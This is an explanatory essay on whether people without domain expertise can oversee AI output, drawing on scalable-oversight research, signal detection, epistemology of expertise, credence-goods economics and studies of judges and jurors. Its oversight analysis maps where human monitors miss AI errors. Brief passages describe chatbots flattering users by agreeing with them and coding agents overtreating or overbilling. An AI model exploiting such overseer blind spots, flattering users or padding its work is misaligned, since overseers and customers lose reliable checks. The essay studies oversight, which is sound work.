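# Can people without domain expertise meaningfully oversee AI in that domain?

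## What oversight without expertise is, and how to measure it

Human oversight of AI means that a person watches what an AI system produces and steps in when something has gone wrong. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define it as deliberate monitoring and intervention, and judge its success by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. The overseer decides whether to accept, reject, correct or escalate the AI's work. Organisations usually give this job to people who know the field, but many overseers lack domain expertise, meaning the knowledge and skill needed to do the work to a professional standard. Specialists also lack it when the AI's work falls outside their specialty. The question is whether people without this expertise can still tell when an AI has done the work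 badly.

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, launched in January 2026. Its creator, Matt Schlicht, wrote on X that he "didn't write one line of code" for it, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal (2026); an AI had built it to his instructions. The site worked and drew wide attention within days, but its database was unprotected. Researchers at the security firm Wiz browsed the site as ordinary visitors and within minutes found a database key in the code that every visitor's browser downloads. Such a key is harmless if the database has rules about which records a stranger may read or change, but Moltbook's had none. Anyone with the key could read 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million login tokens, and could rewrite other people's posts, according to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*. Wiz traced the fault to a single configuration setting, and the repairs took a little over three hours.

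Another security researcher, Jamieson O'Reilly, told Reuters that the site took off before anyone thought to check the database. But a check by somebody without security training might have changed little, because every feature a layperson could try worked and the fault was a missing rule. This was a silent error, a mistake that leaves the output looking complete and passes the available checks. A non-expert in charge of the site could still have asked a specialist to look, and the specialists who did look needed only minutes to find the fault.

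### Who oversees, and what they can decide

Schlicht was in the position of a manager, who is responsible for work that someone or something else did. A manager sees many outputs, can set rules for how the work is done and can usually pay for a second opinion. A patient who asks a chatbot about a drug is a user, who sees one answer, bears the consequences and can ask a doctor.

AI companies pay raters to compare a model's outputs and then train the model on the raters' preferences, so a rater's mistake can affect everything the model later produces. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute that covers this role, assumes that the model knows more about the task than the raters do, and that the outputs have a real quality that may not be apparent when the raters judge them.

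Regulators work from records, complaints and totals, and seldom look at individual outputs. They can order changes to a whole system. A judge, in a courtroom or an experiment, decides between claims that other people or AI systems have prepared, and rarely gathers evidence independently.

Gaube and colleagues sort oversight by what it acts on. Real-time oversight acts on a single output, as when a radiologist corrects an AI's report on one patient. Systemic oversight looks for patterns over many cases and leads to retraining or redesign, and compliance oversight enforces rules and contracts. One person can have more than one of these roles. The radiologist who corrects the report may also tell the developers that the same mistake keeps coming back.

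An overseer can accept, correct, reject or escalate an output, and these decisions require very different amounts of knowledge. Accepting requires none, so it is the easy default. Correcting requires knowing what the right output looks like, which is close to being able to do the work. Rejecting requires only a good reason to think something is wrong. Escalating requires even less knowledge, just a suspicion, but it also requires someone competent to escalate to, and a rater who sees only two answers and two buttons may not have anyone. Non-experts therefore depend heavily on rejecting and escalating, so what happens to an output after they flag it matters a great deal.

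### When checking is easier than doing

People can often check work they could not have done. Someone who cannot solve a cubic equation can check a proposed solution by plugging it into the equation with a calculator. A checker also needs to find only one error to reject an answer, while whoever produced it had to get every step right.

*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) builds on this second asymmetry. Its method gives experts questions that are too broad for any one specialist. They can't supply the answer, but they can say that a particular option is wrong. These judgments can be used to estimate an AI's error rate without anyone knowing the correct answers. Suppose each question has four options, and an expert rules out one of the three wrong ones at random. The AI's wrong answers will match the ruled-out option a third of the time, and its right answers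 never will. If experts have ruled out 5% of the AI's answers, its error rate is therefore about 15%. But experts will tend to choose the options that are easiest to rule out, rather than choosing at random. A capable AI will avoid those same options, so the estimate will be too low.

Scalable oversight is the study of methods meant to let weaker judges supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. UK AISI describes the general strategy as reducing hard problems to easier ones that humans can judge reliably.

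Checking loses its advantage over doing the work when no easy test exists. UK AISI gives the example of human judges who have to assess code by reading it but can't tell from reading whether or how it will run. Omissions are harder to catch than visible mistakes because the checker has to know already what should be there. Accepting an output is also harder to justify than rejecting it, since one flaw is enough to reject it, but accepting it with good reason requires ruling out every flaw that matters. That can take as much knowledge as doing the work.

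A diligent non-expert can also miss errors. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) is a collection of solutions with known mistakes. It includes faulty answers to graduate-level science questions, written by experts who were told to make the errors convincing to a non-expert with a calculator and time to look up formulas online. An overseer can verify everything that is easy to verify in such a solution and still believe it.

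The volume of AI output can also make oversight difficult. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan et al., 2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists a sample solution and 20 minutes to review 82 student answers that an AI had graded, or under 15 seconds an answer. Participants often went through the tests one by one and found this ineffective and frustrating, even though they knew the subject and had the solution.

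### Catch rate, false alarms and the deference baseline

An overseer's performance can be measured with two rates. The catch rate is the share of the AI's wrong outputs that the overseer flags or corrects. The false-alarm rate is the share of its right outputs that the overseer rejects. Neither rate means much alone, because someone who rejects everything has a perfect catch rate, and someone who rejects 30% of outputs at random will catch 30% of the errors on average.

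Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a person gathers cues until they have enough evidence to intervene. An overseer who requires less evidence will catch more errors but also raise more false alarms, because they are more sceptical of all work, good or bad. Sensitivity is the ability to tell good expert work from bad, and it can be measured by the gap between the rate of caught errors and the rate of false alarms.

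Suppose an AI produces 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong. The overseer rejects 30 of the wrong ones and 45 of the right ones.

| | Overseer flags | Overseer accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| AI right | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 75 | 925 | 1,000 |

The catch rate is 30% and the false-alarm rate is 5%. Of the 75 flags, 40% are correct. Of the 925 accepted outputs, 70 are wrong, an error rate of 7.6%, compared with 10% before review. An overseer who flagged 75 outputs at random would have caught seven or eight errors and left the rate at 10%, so the overseer in the table has some sensitivity to errors, but not a lot.

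Whether that is worth having depends on what the organisation does with flagged outputs. If it discards them, it avoids 30 errors and loses 45 good outputs. Leaving aside the overseer's time, it gains only if the average error does more than 1.5 times as much harm as the average good output does good.

The calculation changes if an expert reviews the outputs the overseer flags. Suppose the overseer's check costs $2 per output, an expert's review costs $100, and the expert is always right. Checking all 1,000 outputs and reviewing the 75 flagged ones then costs $9,500 and removes 30 errors, at about $317 each, so it is worthwhile if an undetected error costs more than that. Experts working without the overseer would have to review ten outputs on average to find one error, at $1,000 per error. The overseer therefore makes expert time four times as productive, and the combined process is cheaper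 than expert review alone until the price of a check reaches $22.50. However, 70 errors still go undetected, and the catch rate doesn't reflect how serious they are, because it gives a misplaced comma the same weight as a lethal dose.

In a third arrangement, the overseer's verdict replaces the AI's, with no expert involved and no outputs discarded. Suppose the 1,000 outputs are yes-or-no answers, so that rejecting one answer means giving the other. If the overseer changes 30 wrong answers to right ones and 45 right answers to wrong ones, accuracy falls from 90% without oversight to 88.5% with it.

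That 90% is the deference baseline, the accuracy a person would reach by accepting everything the AI says. Useful oversight must beat it. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies that gave people extra help judging a model's answers to questions from several fields. One study gave them opposing arguments, and the other gave them guidance on what to research. Neither group did better overall than people who simply talked to the model. The paper concludes that it is hard to provide meaningful help when a person and a model together are meant to outperform a model that is already highly accurate.

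The baseline also rises as AI improves, so an overseer whose skill stays the same becomes less useful. If 10 outputs in 1,000 are wrong instead of 100, an overseer with the same catch and false-alarm rates catches three errors and rejects about 50 good outputs. Fewer than 6% of the overseer's flags are correct, and each error caught costs about $2,400 at the prices above.

### Why overall accuracy misleads

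*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) separates these matters by using q0 for human accuracy on the items the model gets wrong and q1 for human accuracy on the items it gets right. In the yes-or-no example, q0 is 0.30, the catch rate, and q1 is 0.95, one minus the false-alarm rate. When a question has more than two possible answers, q0 can be lower than the catch rate, because a person can see that the AI is wrong and still give another wrong answer.

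Two further quantities refer to all items together. The opportunity, Ω, is the share on which the human is right and the model wrong. The risk, R, is the share on which the human is wrong and the model right. If p is the model's accuracy, then

Ω = (1 − p) × q0

R = p × (1 − q1)

and human accuracy exceeds the model's by exactly Ω − R. In the example Ω is 3% and R is 4.5%, which accounts for the drop of one and a half points. A perfect referee who always knew whose answer to take would reach p + Ω, or 93%. That is also what the organisation gets by sending all 75 flags to an infallible expert. So Ω sets the limit on what the overseer's judgement can add, and R shows what it costs to follow that judgement blindly.

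Most reports of human performance give a single accuracy figure, which is a weighted average:

overall accuracy = (1 − p) × q0 + p × q1

When the AI is right 90% of the time, q1 has nine times the weight of q0 in overall accuracy. An overseer who copies every AI answer has a q0 of zero and a q1 of one, and scores 90%. The overseer in the table, who catches 30 errors, scores 88.5%, so choosing overseers by accuracy would favor the copier. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output and neglect evidence against it, makes people more like the copier and can raise their accuracy. Shi and colleagues also recorded this pattern in a study. People were more accurate overall with one form of AI assistance than without it (64.5% against 62.5%), but their q0 was lower (21.8% against 36.2%).

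Measuring q0 requires knowing which outputs were wrong, and in daily use nobody knows this. Researchers therefore use questions with reliable answer keys, or they plant errors and count how many of them people find. They also need many errors, which take longer to collect when the AI is better. If an overseer catches 30 out of 100 errors, the 95% confidence interval for their true catch rate is about 21% to 40%. If they catch 3 out of 10, the interval widens to about 7% to 65%.

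### How wide the gap is

The best-known measurement of the gap between experts and skilled non-experts comes from GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that David Rein and colleagues published in 2023. Domain experts wrote the questions so that a web search would not reveal the answer. According to the summary in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), highly skilled non-experts with unrestricted web access averaged more than half an hour per question and got 34% right, compared with 25% for guessing among the four options. Experts in the relevant field scored 65%, or 74% after discounting answers they recognised as mistakes.

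Correcting for guessing widens the gap. A person who knows the answers to 12% of such questions and guesses the rest will score 34%, while a score of 65% corresponds to knowing 53%. Lack of effort is an unlikely explanation, since Rein's team paid large bonuses for correct answers.

AI systems have since outscored both groups. Developers mostly test on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. GPT-4 scored 39% when the benchmark came out. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* lists 50% for OpenAI's GPT-4o of May 2024 and 95.45% for the leading model on 1 September 2026. The highest score in Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* is 96.3%, for GPT-6 Astra. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models, and Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped it from its main index on 4 September because models had saturated it.

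The human and AI percentages are not directly comparable. The human scores come from the broader collection, while the AI scores come from Diamond, which contains only questions that at most one in three non-experts answered correctly. Non-experts therefore do badly on Diamond partly because of how its questions were chosen. But no plausible adjustment would eliminate a sixty-point gap. The deference baseline on questions of this type is now around 95%, so an outsider who replaced the AI's answer with a different one would nearly always be replacing a correct answer with a wrong one.

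GPQA, however, tests whether people can answer questions, while an overseer has to check the AI's answers. Someone who could not have worked out a reaction mechanism may still notice that the AI's explanation contradicts itself, or that a source it cites says something different. The 34% shows how little non-experts can contribute by answering the questions themselves, but not how many of the AI's mistakes they would find if they could read its reasoning. Leading models now make too few errors on Diamond to measure this well, because a score of 96.3% leaves about seven wrong answers, and some of those may be faults in the answer key. *FindTheFlaws* gets around this shortage by supplying planted errors for 191 of the 198 Diamond questions.

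### What makes oversight meaningful

Catching an error helps only if the overseer can act on it. Faas and colleagues adopt four conditions for effective oversight from Sterz and colleagues. An overseer needs causal power (the means to intervene), epistemic access (enough knowledge to recognise a risk and deal with it), self-control (which fatigue can take away) and fitting intentions (the will to do the job properly). A lack of domain expertise directly weakens epistemic access. The other three conditions can fail in an expert as easily as in a layperson. Gaube and colleagues warn of arrangements that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them any real ability to prevent it.

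Oversight by a non-expert is meaningful if it leads to better results than accepting everything the AI produces, if it prevents enough harm to justify the checking time, expert reviews and rejected good work, and if the overseer has the power to act on what they find. The overseer who catches 30 of every 100 errors can meet that standard if an expert reviews what they flag, but not if their own answer is final.

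## Credentials, track records and incentives as evidence

Someone who cannot judge a piece of work can still judge whoever did it, as patients do when they choose a surgeon. The philosopher John Hardwig (1985) argued in *Epistemic Dependence* that if A has evidence for a claim, and B has none but has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons, then B may reasonably believe the claim too, even if B could never gather or understand the evidence.

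Hardwig concluded from this that laypeople cannot rationally reject the view of someone they accept as an expert, and that a patient with two conflicting opinions should not read up on the illness and make their own diagnosis. Laypeople also cannot easily check who is an expert. A patient can expose the more obvious quacks by asking the right questions, but generally needs a doctor's knowledge to confirm that a doctor is incompetent. The patient can ask other doctors, but then depends on them instead.

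For an overseer who accepts that an AI knows more than they do, Hardwig's rule amounts to the deference baseline. Evidence about the AI can help them decide whether to defer, or which of several systems to defer to. But a licence or test score is the same for every answer a system gives, so an overseer who knows only that cannot tell the system's right answers from its wrong ones and has no sensitivity.

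### Goldman's five sources

Deference gives no guidance when experts disagree. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asked how a novice could choose between two of them and listed five sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by third parties (including formal credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

Most premises in an expert's argument are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that a novice cannot tell whether they are true. A novice may still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered, and may take this as a sign of greater knowledge. Goldman is warier of quick and smooth delivery, because coached witnesses have it too. Language models have made that cue nearly useless, because they can produce a prompt, orderly reply in the vocabulary of almost any field, whether or not the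 reply is correct. A reader who associates such prose with years of training may treat it as a credential.

Goldman regards real credentials as a form of agreement, since established experts award them to people who have mastered what those experts consider fundamental. A credential is only as reliable as the judgement of whoever awards it. AI systems acquire something similar by passing examinations written for people. But a medical examination tests a small sample of what a candidate has learned, and the licensing authority also relies on years of supervised practice. A model has had no such practice, and its training data may have included the examination questions. A high score is still evidence of knowledge, but it supports fewer conclusions about a model than about a doctor.

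On interests, Goldman cites a 1999 study by Mark Friedberg and colleagues of published research on new cancer drugs. Of the studies funded by nonprofits, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Companies may have chosen to fund research on their more promising drugs, so bias may not explain the whole difference. Either way, a reader learns little when a company-funded study doesn't reach an unfavourable conclusion, since so few do.

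Goldman thinks track records may be the best of the five sources of evidence. He argues that novices can check some of an expert's past answers without knowing the subject, because a question can be esoteric at one time and easy at another. Few people can predict an eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130, but anyone there on the day can see whether it happens. Similarly, a car owner who could not have named the right repair can see that the car now runs. Once novices have verified a few experts this way, they can extend some trust to the people those experts train or recommend.

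### When agreement adds nothing

Suppose two doctors, Adams and Baker, each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time, and a patient initially thinks yes and no are equally likely. If Adams says yes, the odds on yes become 4 to 1, or 80%. If Baker has examined the patient independently and also says yes, the odds become 16 to 1, or 94%. If Baker repeats whatever Adams says, the odds stay at 4 to 1.

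They also stay there if Baker goes along with Adams only 70% of the time, provided that Baker is just as likely to do so when Adams is wrong as when Adams is right. Goldman calls someone like this a non-discriminating reflector. His proof turns on a ratio, by which the patient should multiply the odds after hearing Baker agree:

P(Baker says yes, if Adams says yes and is right) ÷ P(Baker says yes, if Adams says yes and is wrong)

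The ratio is 1 for a non-discriminating reflector. If Baker endorses 95% of Adams's correct answers and 80% of the mistaken ones, the ratio is about 1.19, and the patient's confidence rises from 80% to just under 83%.

Two language models that learned from much of the same text, by similar methods, may be closer to that last case than to independence. If so, a user who gets the same answer from three chatbots learns much less than they would from three independent experts who agreed. The chatbots' developers could measure how much less by counting how often one model agrees with another's known mistakes.

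*When experts disagree* (Coady, 2006) replies that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that his proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. Followers can add evidence if they chose their leader well. Suppose a hospital tests ten diagnostic systems and adopts one. The hospital's choice gives an outsider who knew nothing about that system a reason to trust it, even if the hospital's doctors accept its answers without rechecking them. That reason doesn't grow stronger as the doctors accept more answers.

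### How well people judge a source

Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, is more optimistic than Goldman. She holds that anyone with a high-school education and access to the web can assess scientists' expertise, honesty and willingness to answer criticism, and can find out whether the trustworthy ones agree. She ranks expertise in eight steps, from laypeople through scientists in other fields up to leaders of the relevant field. Her signs of dishonesty include conflicts of interest and quotations taken out of context.

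Her most useful test is for what she calls dialogic irrationality. For example, a critic of evolution claims there are no transitional fossils, a palaeontologist lists a series of them leading to modern whales, and the critic repeats the claim. A listener who knows nothing about fossils can tell the critic has not answered.

People may be able to pick good experts and still not do it. Anderson tried her criteria on climate change. The first results of a simple web search led to a survey of the scientific literature in which 75% of papers accepted human-caused warming, 25% took no position and none rejected it. Yet many Americans did not accept the consensus, which Anderson blames on irresponsible media, social circles divided by party, and a tendency to distrust experts whose findings clash with one's values.

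Climate change is also an unusually easy case, with formal consensus reports and a long public debate. Someone asking about a rare drug interaction will find nothing comparable. High schools also don't teach students to recognise fabricated data. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* doubts that laypeople can reliably reach a better-justified judgement when experts disagree, and recommends giving up the search for a solution.

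AI weakens some of Anderson's tests further. Chatbots have no prizes or funding history, and they rarely just repeat a claim when someone objects to it. They tend instead to agree with the user, which is easy to mistake for openness to evidence.

*Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (Cheng, Chan and colleagues, 2026) examines how people respond to AI medical analyses of very different quality. The 162 participants, recruited online, reported medical training or clinical experience, so they should have done better than laypeople. Each answered about six questions from the US medical licensing examination. After each answer, they read an analysis by one of eight models and could change their answer. Average accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%, but the models were right in 65% of the trials, so participants would have scored higher by adopting every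 AI answer.

The participants did respond somewhat to whether the model was correct. When they started with a wrong answer, they switched to the right one 36.4% of the time if the model was correct and 17.4% of the time if it was not. When they started with the right answer, they switched to a wrong one 5.6% of the time if the model was correct and 10.3% of the time if it was not.

Participants were less good at telling which models deserved attention. They changed their answers after 30.0% of the analyses from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was right on 93.4% of its questions, and after 30.9% of those from a small Llama variant that was right half the time. Another variant of the same small model was equally accurate but prompted changes only 19.0% of the time, which suggests that presentation mattered as well as content. These rates are rough because there were only a little over a hundred answers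 per model on average.

In 58.9% of the explanations that Cheng and colleagues coded, participants had changed their minds because they deferred to the AI as a reliable or expert source. Each participant had seen only a handful of analyses, from different models, so they had almost no track record to base that trust on.

### Incentives and credence goods

Goldman's method of checking track records depends on the truth eventually becoming known, but buyers cannot fully judge the quality of some services even after receiving them. Economists call these credence goods, a category that Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced in 1973. For example, if a car runs after a repair, the owner knows that the mechanic did enough, but not whether a cheaper repair would have worked.

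*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) distinguishes three ways a seller can exploit a customer's ignorance. *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) illustrates them with a car's broken cooler. A mechanic undertreats by replacing only a gasket when the car needs a new cooler, overtreats by replacing the cooler when a new gasket would have been enough, and overcharges by replacing the gasket but billing for a cooler.

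Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2020), in *Health Services as Credence Goods*, measured overtreatment by sending one patient with healthy teeth to 180 dentists. Fifty of them, or 28%, recommended treatment. Some may have been mistaken rather than dishonest, but a patient could not have told which. Dentists in areas with many competitors recommended unnecessary treatment about as often as others. Dentists with shorter waiting times did so more often, possibly because they had appointments to fill.

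A second opinion would have helped, because two dentists picked at random from the 180 would both have recommended treatment only about 8% of the time. Asking one AI system twice doesn't protect against a mistake it makes consistently.

Dulleck and Kerschbamer discuss three remedies:

- **Liability** obliges the seller to solve the problem, which rules out undertreatment. Prices then tend towards a flat fee for any repair, and under a flat fee the mechanic gains nothing by fitting or billing for a needless cooler.
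- **Verifiability** means that the customer can see what the seller did, for instance by asking for the old parts. This rules out overcharging. It also removes the motive for the other two frauds if the seller earns the same profit on every job. Suppose a gasket job costs the mechanic $40 and a cooler job $300. At prices of $100 and $360, either one earns $60.
- **Separating diagnosis from treatment** means that whoever recommends the repair does not profit from it.

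The standard model, as *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) applies it in an experiment on generative AI, predicts that either liability or verifiability would double the market's total income, from 12 units to 24. But when Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, ran such a market in the laboratory with human sellers over 16 rounds, liability improved it a great deal and verifiability hardly at all. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer attribute this to differences in how sellers feel about their customers. When honesty and cheating earn equal profits, sellers have no financial reason to choose either, and a spiteful seller will cheat.

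Separation also has drawbacks. In an experiment by Greiner and colleagues (2017), which Balafoutas and Kerschbamer also review, it cut overtreatment by 26% but raised undertreatment by 19%, and the overall gain was not statistically significant.

The company that sells an AI system has a commercial interest in how people use it, even though the system itself earns no commission. The company might answer a hard question with a cheap model, which would be undertreatment. A coding agent that rewrites a whole module to fix one line is overtreating if the customer pays by usage, and a company that bills for reasoning the customer cannot read could overcharge. Detailed logs would provide verifiability, but a layperson who reads that the agent rewrote the module still wouldn't know whether the rewrite was necessary. If the laboratory results carry over to AI, requiring vendors to pay for failures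 would protect customers better. But vendors would pay only for failures that somebody notices, so the requirement would do little about silent errors.

These remedies also assume that the seller knows what the customer needs. Dulleck and Kerschbamer set aside differences in experts' ability. Better incentives may stop a company from selling needless work, but a model can still be wrong even when nobody has a reason to bias it.

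### Track records and the case at hand

An AI's track record is much easier to obtain than an expert witness's, since jurors cannot look up how often a witness has been right. A hospital can run a model on thousands of old cases with known outcomes before any patient depends on it, and the results apply to everyone who uses the same version. But an update can make these results obsolete, and even a current record is an average over the cases the testers chose.

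Suppose a system is right on 98% of routine cases, which make up 90% of the total, and on 60% of unusual ones. Its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 60% = 94.2%.

| | Cases | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 900 | 882 | 18 |
| Unusual | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Total | 1,000 | 942 | 58 |

A user who cannot tell routine cases from unusual ones will put 94.2% confidence in every answer. That is slightly too low for routine cases and 34 percentage points too high for unusual ones, which account for more than two thirds of the errors. The figure can also be wrong overall if the user sees a different mix of cases. In a clinic where half the patients are unusual cases, the same system would be right only 79% of the time.

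Being unable to recognise the unusual cases can cost a user money. Suppose an error costs $1,000, and an expert review costs $100 and always finds the error. A user who sees only the average error rate expects to lose $58 per case without review, so a $100 review isn't worth buying, and errors across the 1,000 cases cost $58,000. A user who could recognise the unusual cases would send only those for review. The reviews would cost $10,000 and the 18 remaining errors $18,000, for a total of $28,000.

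Recognising that a case is unusual generally takes less knowledge than solving it, and is useful even when done imperfectly. Suppose an overseer spots 70 of the 100 unusual cases and mistakes 90 routine ones for unusual. If the AI errs as often on the unusual cases the overseer spots as on those they miss, the 160 cases sent for review contain about 30 of the 58 errors, and the total cost falls to roughly $44,000. The overseer achieves a catch rate of 51% and a false-alarm rate of 14% without judging any of the AI's answers.

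## What judges and jurors catch in an expert's argument

An overseer can also examine the expert's argument, and courts regularly ask non-experts to do this. In an American jury trial, the judge decides whether the jurors may hear an expert, and the jurors decide how much of the testimony to believe. Few judges or jurors know the expert's field, and they cannot wait for the science to settle. *The State of Science in the Courtroom* (Petroff, 2025) describes federal judges who often have to make definitive decisions on uncertain evidence.

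A judge can admit or exclude a study. Excluding it catches an error if the study is flawed and is a false alarm if the study is sound. Psychologists have tested how well people make such judgements by showing some participants a sound study and others the same study with a flaw added.

### The Daubert questions

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), two families claimed that Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, had caused their children's birth defects. Their experts relied on animal studies, the drug's chemical structure and a reanalysis of published human data. The company's expert had reviewed more than 30 published studies, none of which found that the drug caused malformations. Lower courts excluded the families' evidence because the field did not generally accept their experts' methods. The US Supreme Court held that general acceptance was no longer the sole test and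 that federal judges must assess the reliability of an expert's method themselves. It suggested five factors for them to consider.

A judge can turn each factor into a question. Suppose a witness testifies that a suspect's shoe left a print at a burglary.

A judge can ask whether the method has been tested by having examiners match prints to shoes when somebody else knows the right answers. This factor is based on falsifiability, which means that some possible result would show the claim to be wrong. If a witness attributes every mismatch to wear on the sole, no print could refute the witness's claim.

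A witness might say that a method for matching shoe prints is wrong 1% of the time, but that doesn't make a match 99% certain to be right. Suppose the figure means that examiners wrongly match 1% of the shoes that did not leave the print, and that they correctly match 95% of those that did. If the police compared a burglar's print with the shoes of 200 people, including the burglar, they should expect about two false matches and 0.95 true ones. A match would then identify the burglar only about a third of the time.

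Judges and jurors can ask whether other scientists have reviewed the method. Publication gives them a chance to find mistakes, though reviewers miss some and may never have seen the raw data.

The judge can ask whether there are written standards for applying the method and whether the witness followed them. Without such standards, two examiners might require different numbers of matching marks before declaring a match.

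Whether other people in the field accept a method depends on who counts as the field. For example, shoeprint examiners may all accept a method that statisticians would reject.

Anyone can ask these questions, but the answers about testing and error rates need interpretation. Peer review and general acceptance are easier to establish because other experts have already judged the work, so a judge who relies on them is again largely assessing sources. Chief Justice William Rehnquist, dissenting in part, wrote that he did not know what falsifiability meant here and suspected that some federal judges wouldn't either.

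When the case went back to the appeals court, the judges excluded the families' evidence again. They gave weight to two facts that a layperson can check. None of the experts had studied Bendectin before the litigation, and none had published their findings on it.

### What judges do with the answers

Rehnquist's suspicion was well founded, at least for state judges. *Asking the gatekeepers* (Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues, 2001) surveyed a representative sample of 400 of them. The judges overwhelmingly supported their role as gatekeepers, but only about 5% showed a clear understanding of falsifiability and 4% of error rates. They gave the most weight to general acceptance.

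*Judges and Forensic Science Education* (2021), from the American forensic statistics research centre CSAFE, reports a more recent survey of 164 judges who had attended courses at the National Judicial College. In that survey, the judges still underestimated the error rates of most forensic methods, but by much less than laypeople and lawyers did.

A judge who can't define falsifiability might still recognise a bad study. The psychologists Margaret Bull Kovera and Bradley McAuliff tested this in 2000 by sending 144 Florida judges a description of an expert's research. Some read about a sound study, and others about a version with one of three flaws. To illustrate the flaws, suppose a researcher wants to show that leading questions distort children's memories.

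- If the control group is missing, every child hears leading questions. Perhaps 40% then make mistakes, but nobody knows how many would have made them anyway.
- A confound is a second difference between the groups. The researcher might interview the children who hear leading questions a month later than the others, so that ordinary forgetting could explain their mistakes.
- Experimenter bias can arise when the interviewer knows which result the researcher hopes for, and may nudge the children towards it.

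The quality of the study did not affect whether the judges would admit it, as Kovera recounts in the Association for Psychological Science's *Making science clear in court*. Kovera and Jacqueline Austin Chorn later varied the reliability of an intelligence test that an expert had given to a student. An unreliable test can give the same person quite different scores on different days. Judges were likely to allow the expert's testimony whether or not the test was reliable. The lawyers and mock jurors in that research were also largely insensitive to scientific quality, according to Palo Alto University's *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors*.

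Stricter judges would not solve this. If they exclude sound studies at the same rate as flawed ones, the jury hears the same proportion of bad science as it would with no screening.

Another problem in real courts is that judges usually examine evidence closely only when a lawyer objects to it. Mathers (2023) cites research by Tess Neal and colleagues, who found that courts routinely admit psychological tests with weak measurement properties. Lawyers challenged psychological tests in about 5% of the cases the team examined, and roughly a third of the challenges succeeded.

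### Which flaws jurors notice

Jurors do a little better than these judges, but mainly when the flaw is a missing control group. McAuliff, Kovera and Nunez (2008), in *Can Jurors Recognize Missing Control Groups, Confounds, and Experimenter Bias*, gave 248 people who were eligible for jury service a case summary that included an expert's study. Participants rated the evidence and the expert lower when the study had no control group. They did not lower their ratings when the study was confounded or open to experimenter bias, and none of the flaws changed their verdicts.

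In *I Spy with My Little Eye* (2010), McAuliff and Tejah Duckworth tested 223 participants with a simulated case of child sexual abuse. Again, only the missing control group lowered participants' ratings of the evidence.

People may notice when a study has no comparison because they often ask "compared with what?" in everyday life. A confounded study has a comparison group, so it looks complete, and the reader has to think of another cause that the expert didn't mention. Knowing the subject helps. For example, someone who knows how quickly children forget will see the problem with a month's delay sooner than someone who doesn't.

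Some jurors do let the quality of an expert's research affect their verdicts. In another experiment, McAuliff and Kovera measured participants' need for cognition, or how much they enjoy effortful thinking. High scorers rated a study more favourably when it had a control group, and they found the defendant liable more often when the plaintiff's expert presented the study with the control group. Low scorers did neither. A court cannot count on a jury of high scorers, but an organisation could look for them when choosing overseers.

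In *How methodological cues shape trust in psychological research and legal judgements*, Wiechert, de Groot and colleagues (2026) tested signs of quality that are easier to see. They ran two experiments, each with both laypeople and people with doctorates, with 360 participants in all after exclusions. Everyone read short criminal cases in which research on false memories cast doubt on the prosecution's evidence. They read that the research had either about 10 participants or about 1,000, and rated their confidence in the findings from 0 to 100.

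| Average confidence | About 10 participants | About 1,000 participants |
|---|---|---|
| Doctorates, first experiment | 43 | 70 |
| Laypeople, first experiment | 53 | 68 |
| Doctorates, second experiment | 50 | 73 |
| Laypeople, second experiment | 54 | 65 |

Both groups noticed sample size, but the laypeople responded less to it. The studies' sample sizes were also very different, so a choice between 80 and 200 participants would be a harder test.

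The second experiment also varied the type of study. People with doctorates had more confidence in replications, which repeat earlier work, and in meta-analyses, which combine many studies, than in a single original study. Laypeople rated all three about the same, even though they had read a glossary of the terms and had to answer questions about it correctly before continuing.

None of these features had a clear effect on how guilty participants thought the suspect was. This may be reasonable, because a study showing that leading questions can distort memory doesn't establish that they distorted this witness's memory. Even a perfect study might justify only a small change in that judgment. But participants who found the research more convincing overall did not rate suspects as noticeably less guilty either. Doubting an AI's evidence doesn't help an overseer catch errors if they approve its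 recommendation anyway.

### What cross-examination and training change

In *Daubert*, the Supreme Court expected cross-examination to expose evidence that was weak but admissible. It can do so if the lawyer asks about the specific weakness. *Cross-examination educates jurors about missing control groups in scientific evidence* (Austin and Kovera, 2015) showed that it can teach jurors to take account of a missing control group.

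In *Individual versus group decision making*, a 2017 mock-trial experiment, all participants heard a lawyer ask two experts about matters such as their credentials, and half also heard questions about flaws in the experts' research. The additional questions made individual participants' verdicts more likely to favour the side with the stronger science. The other traditional safeguard is an opposing expert, who may also tell the lawyer what to ask.

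The lawyers in Chorn and Kovera's research were about as insensitive to quality as the judges, so without such help, the flaws that jurors most need pointed out may never come up. An overseer questioning an AI has the same difficulty. Anyone can memorise the question "Is there a confound?", but if the AI confidently answers "no", the overseer can't follow up without a particular confound in mind.

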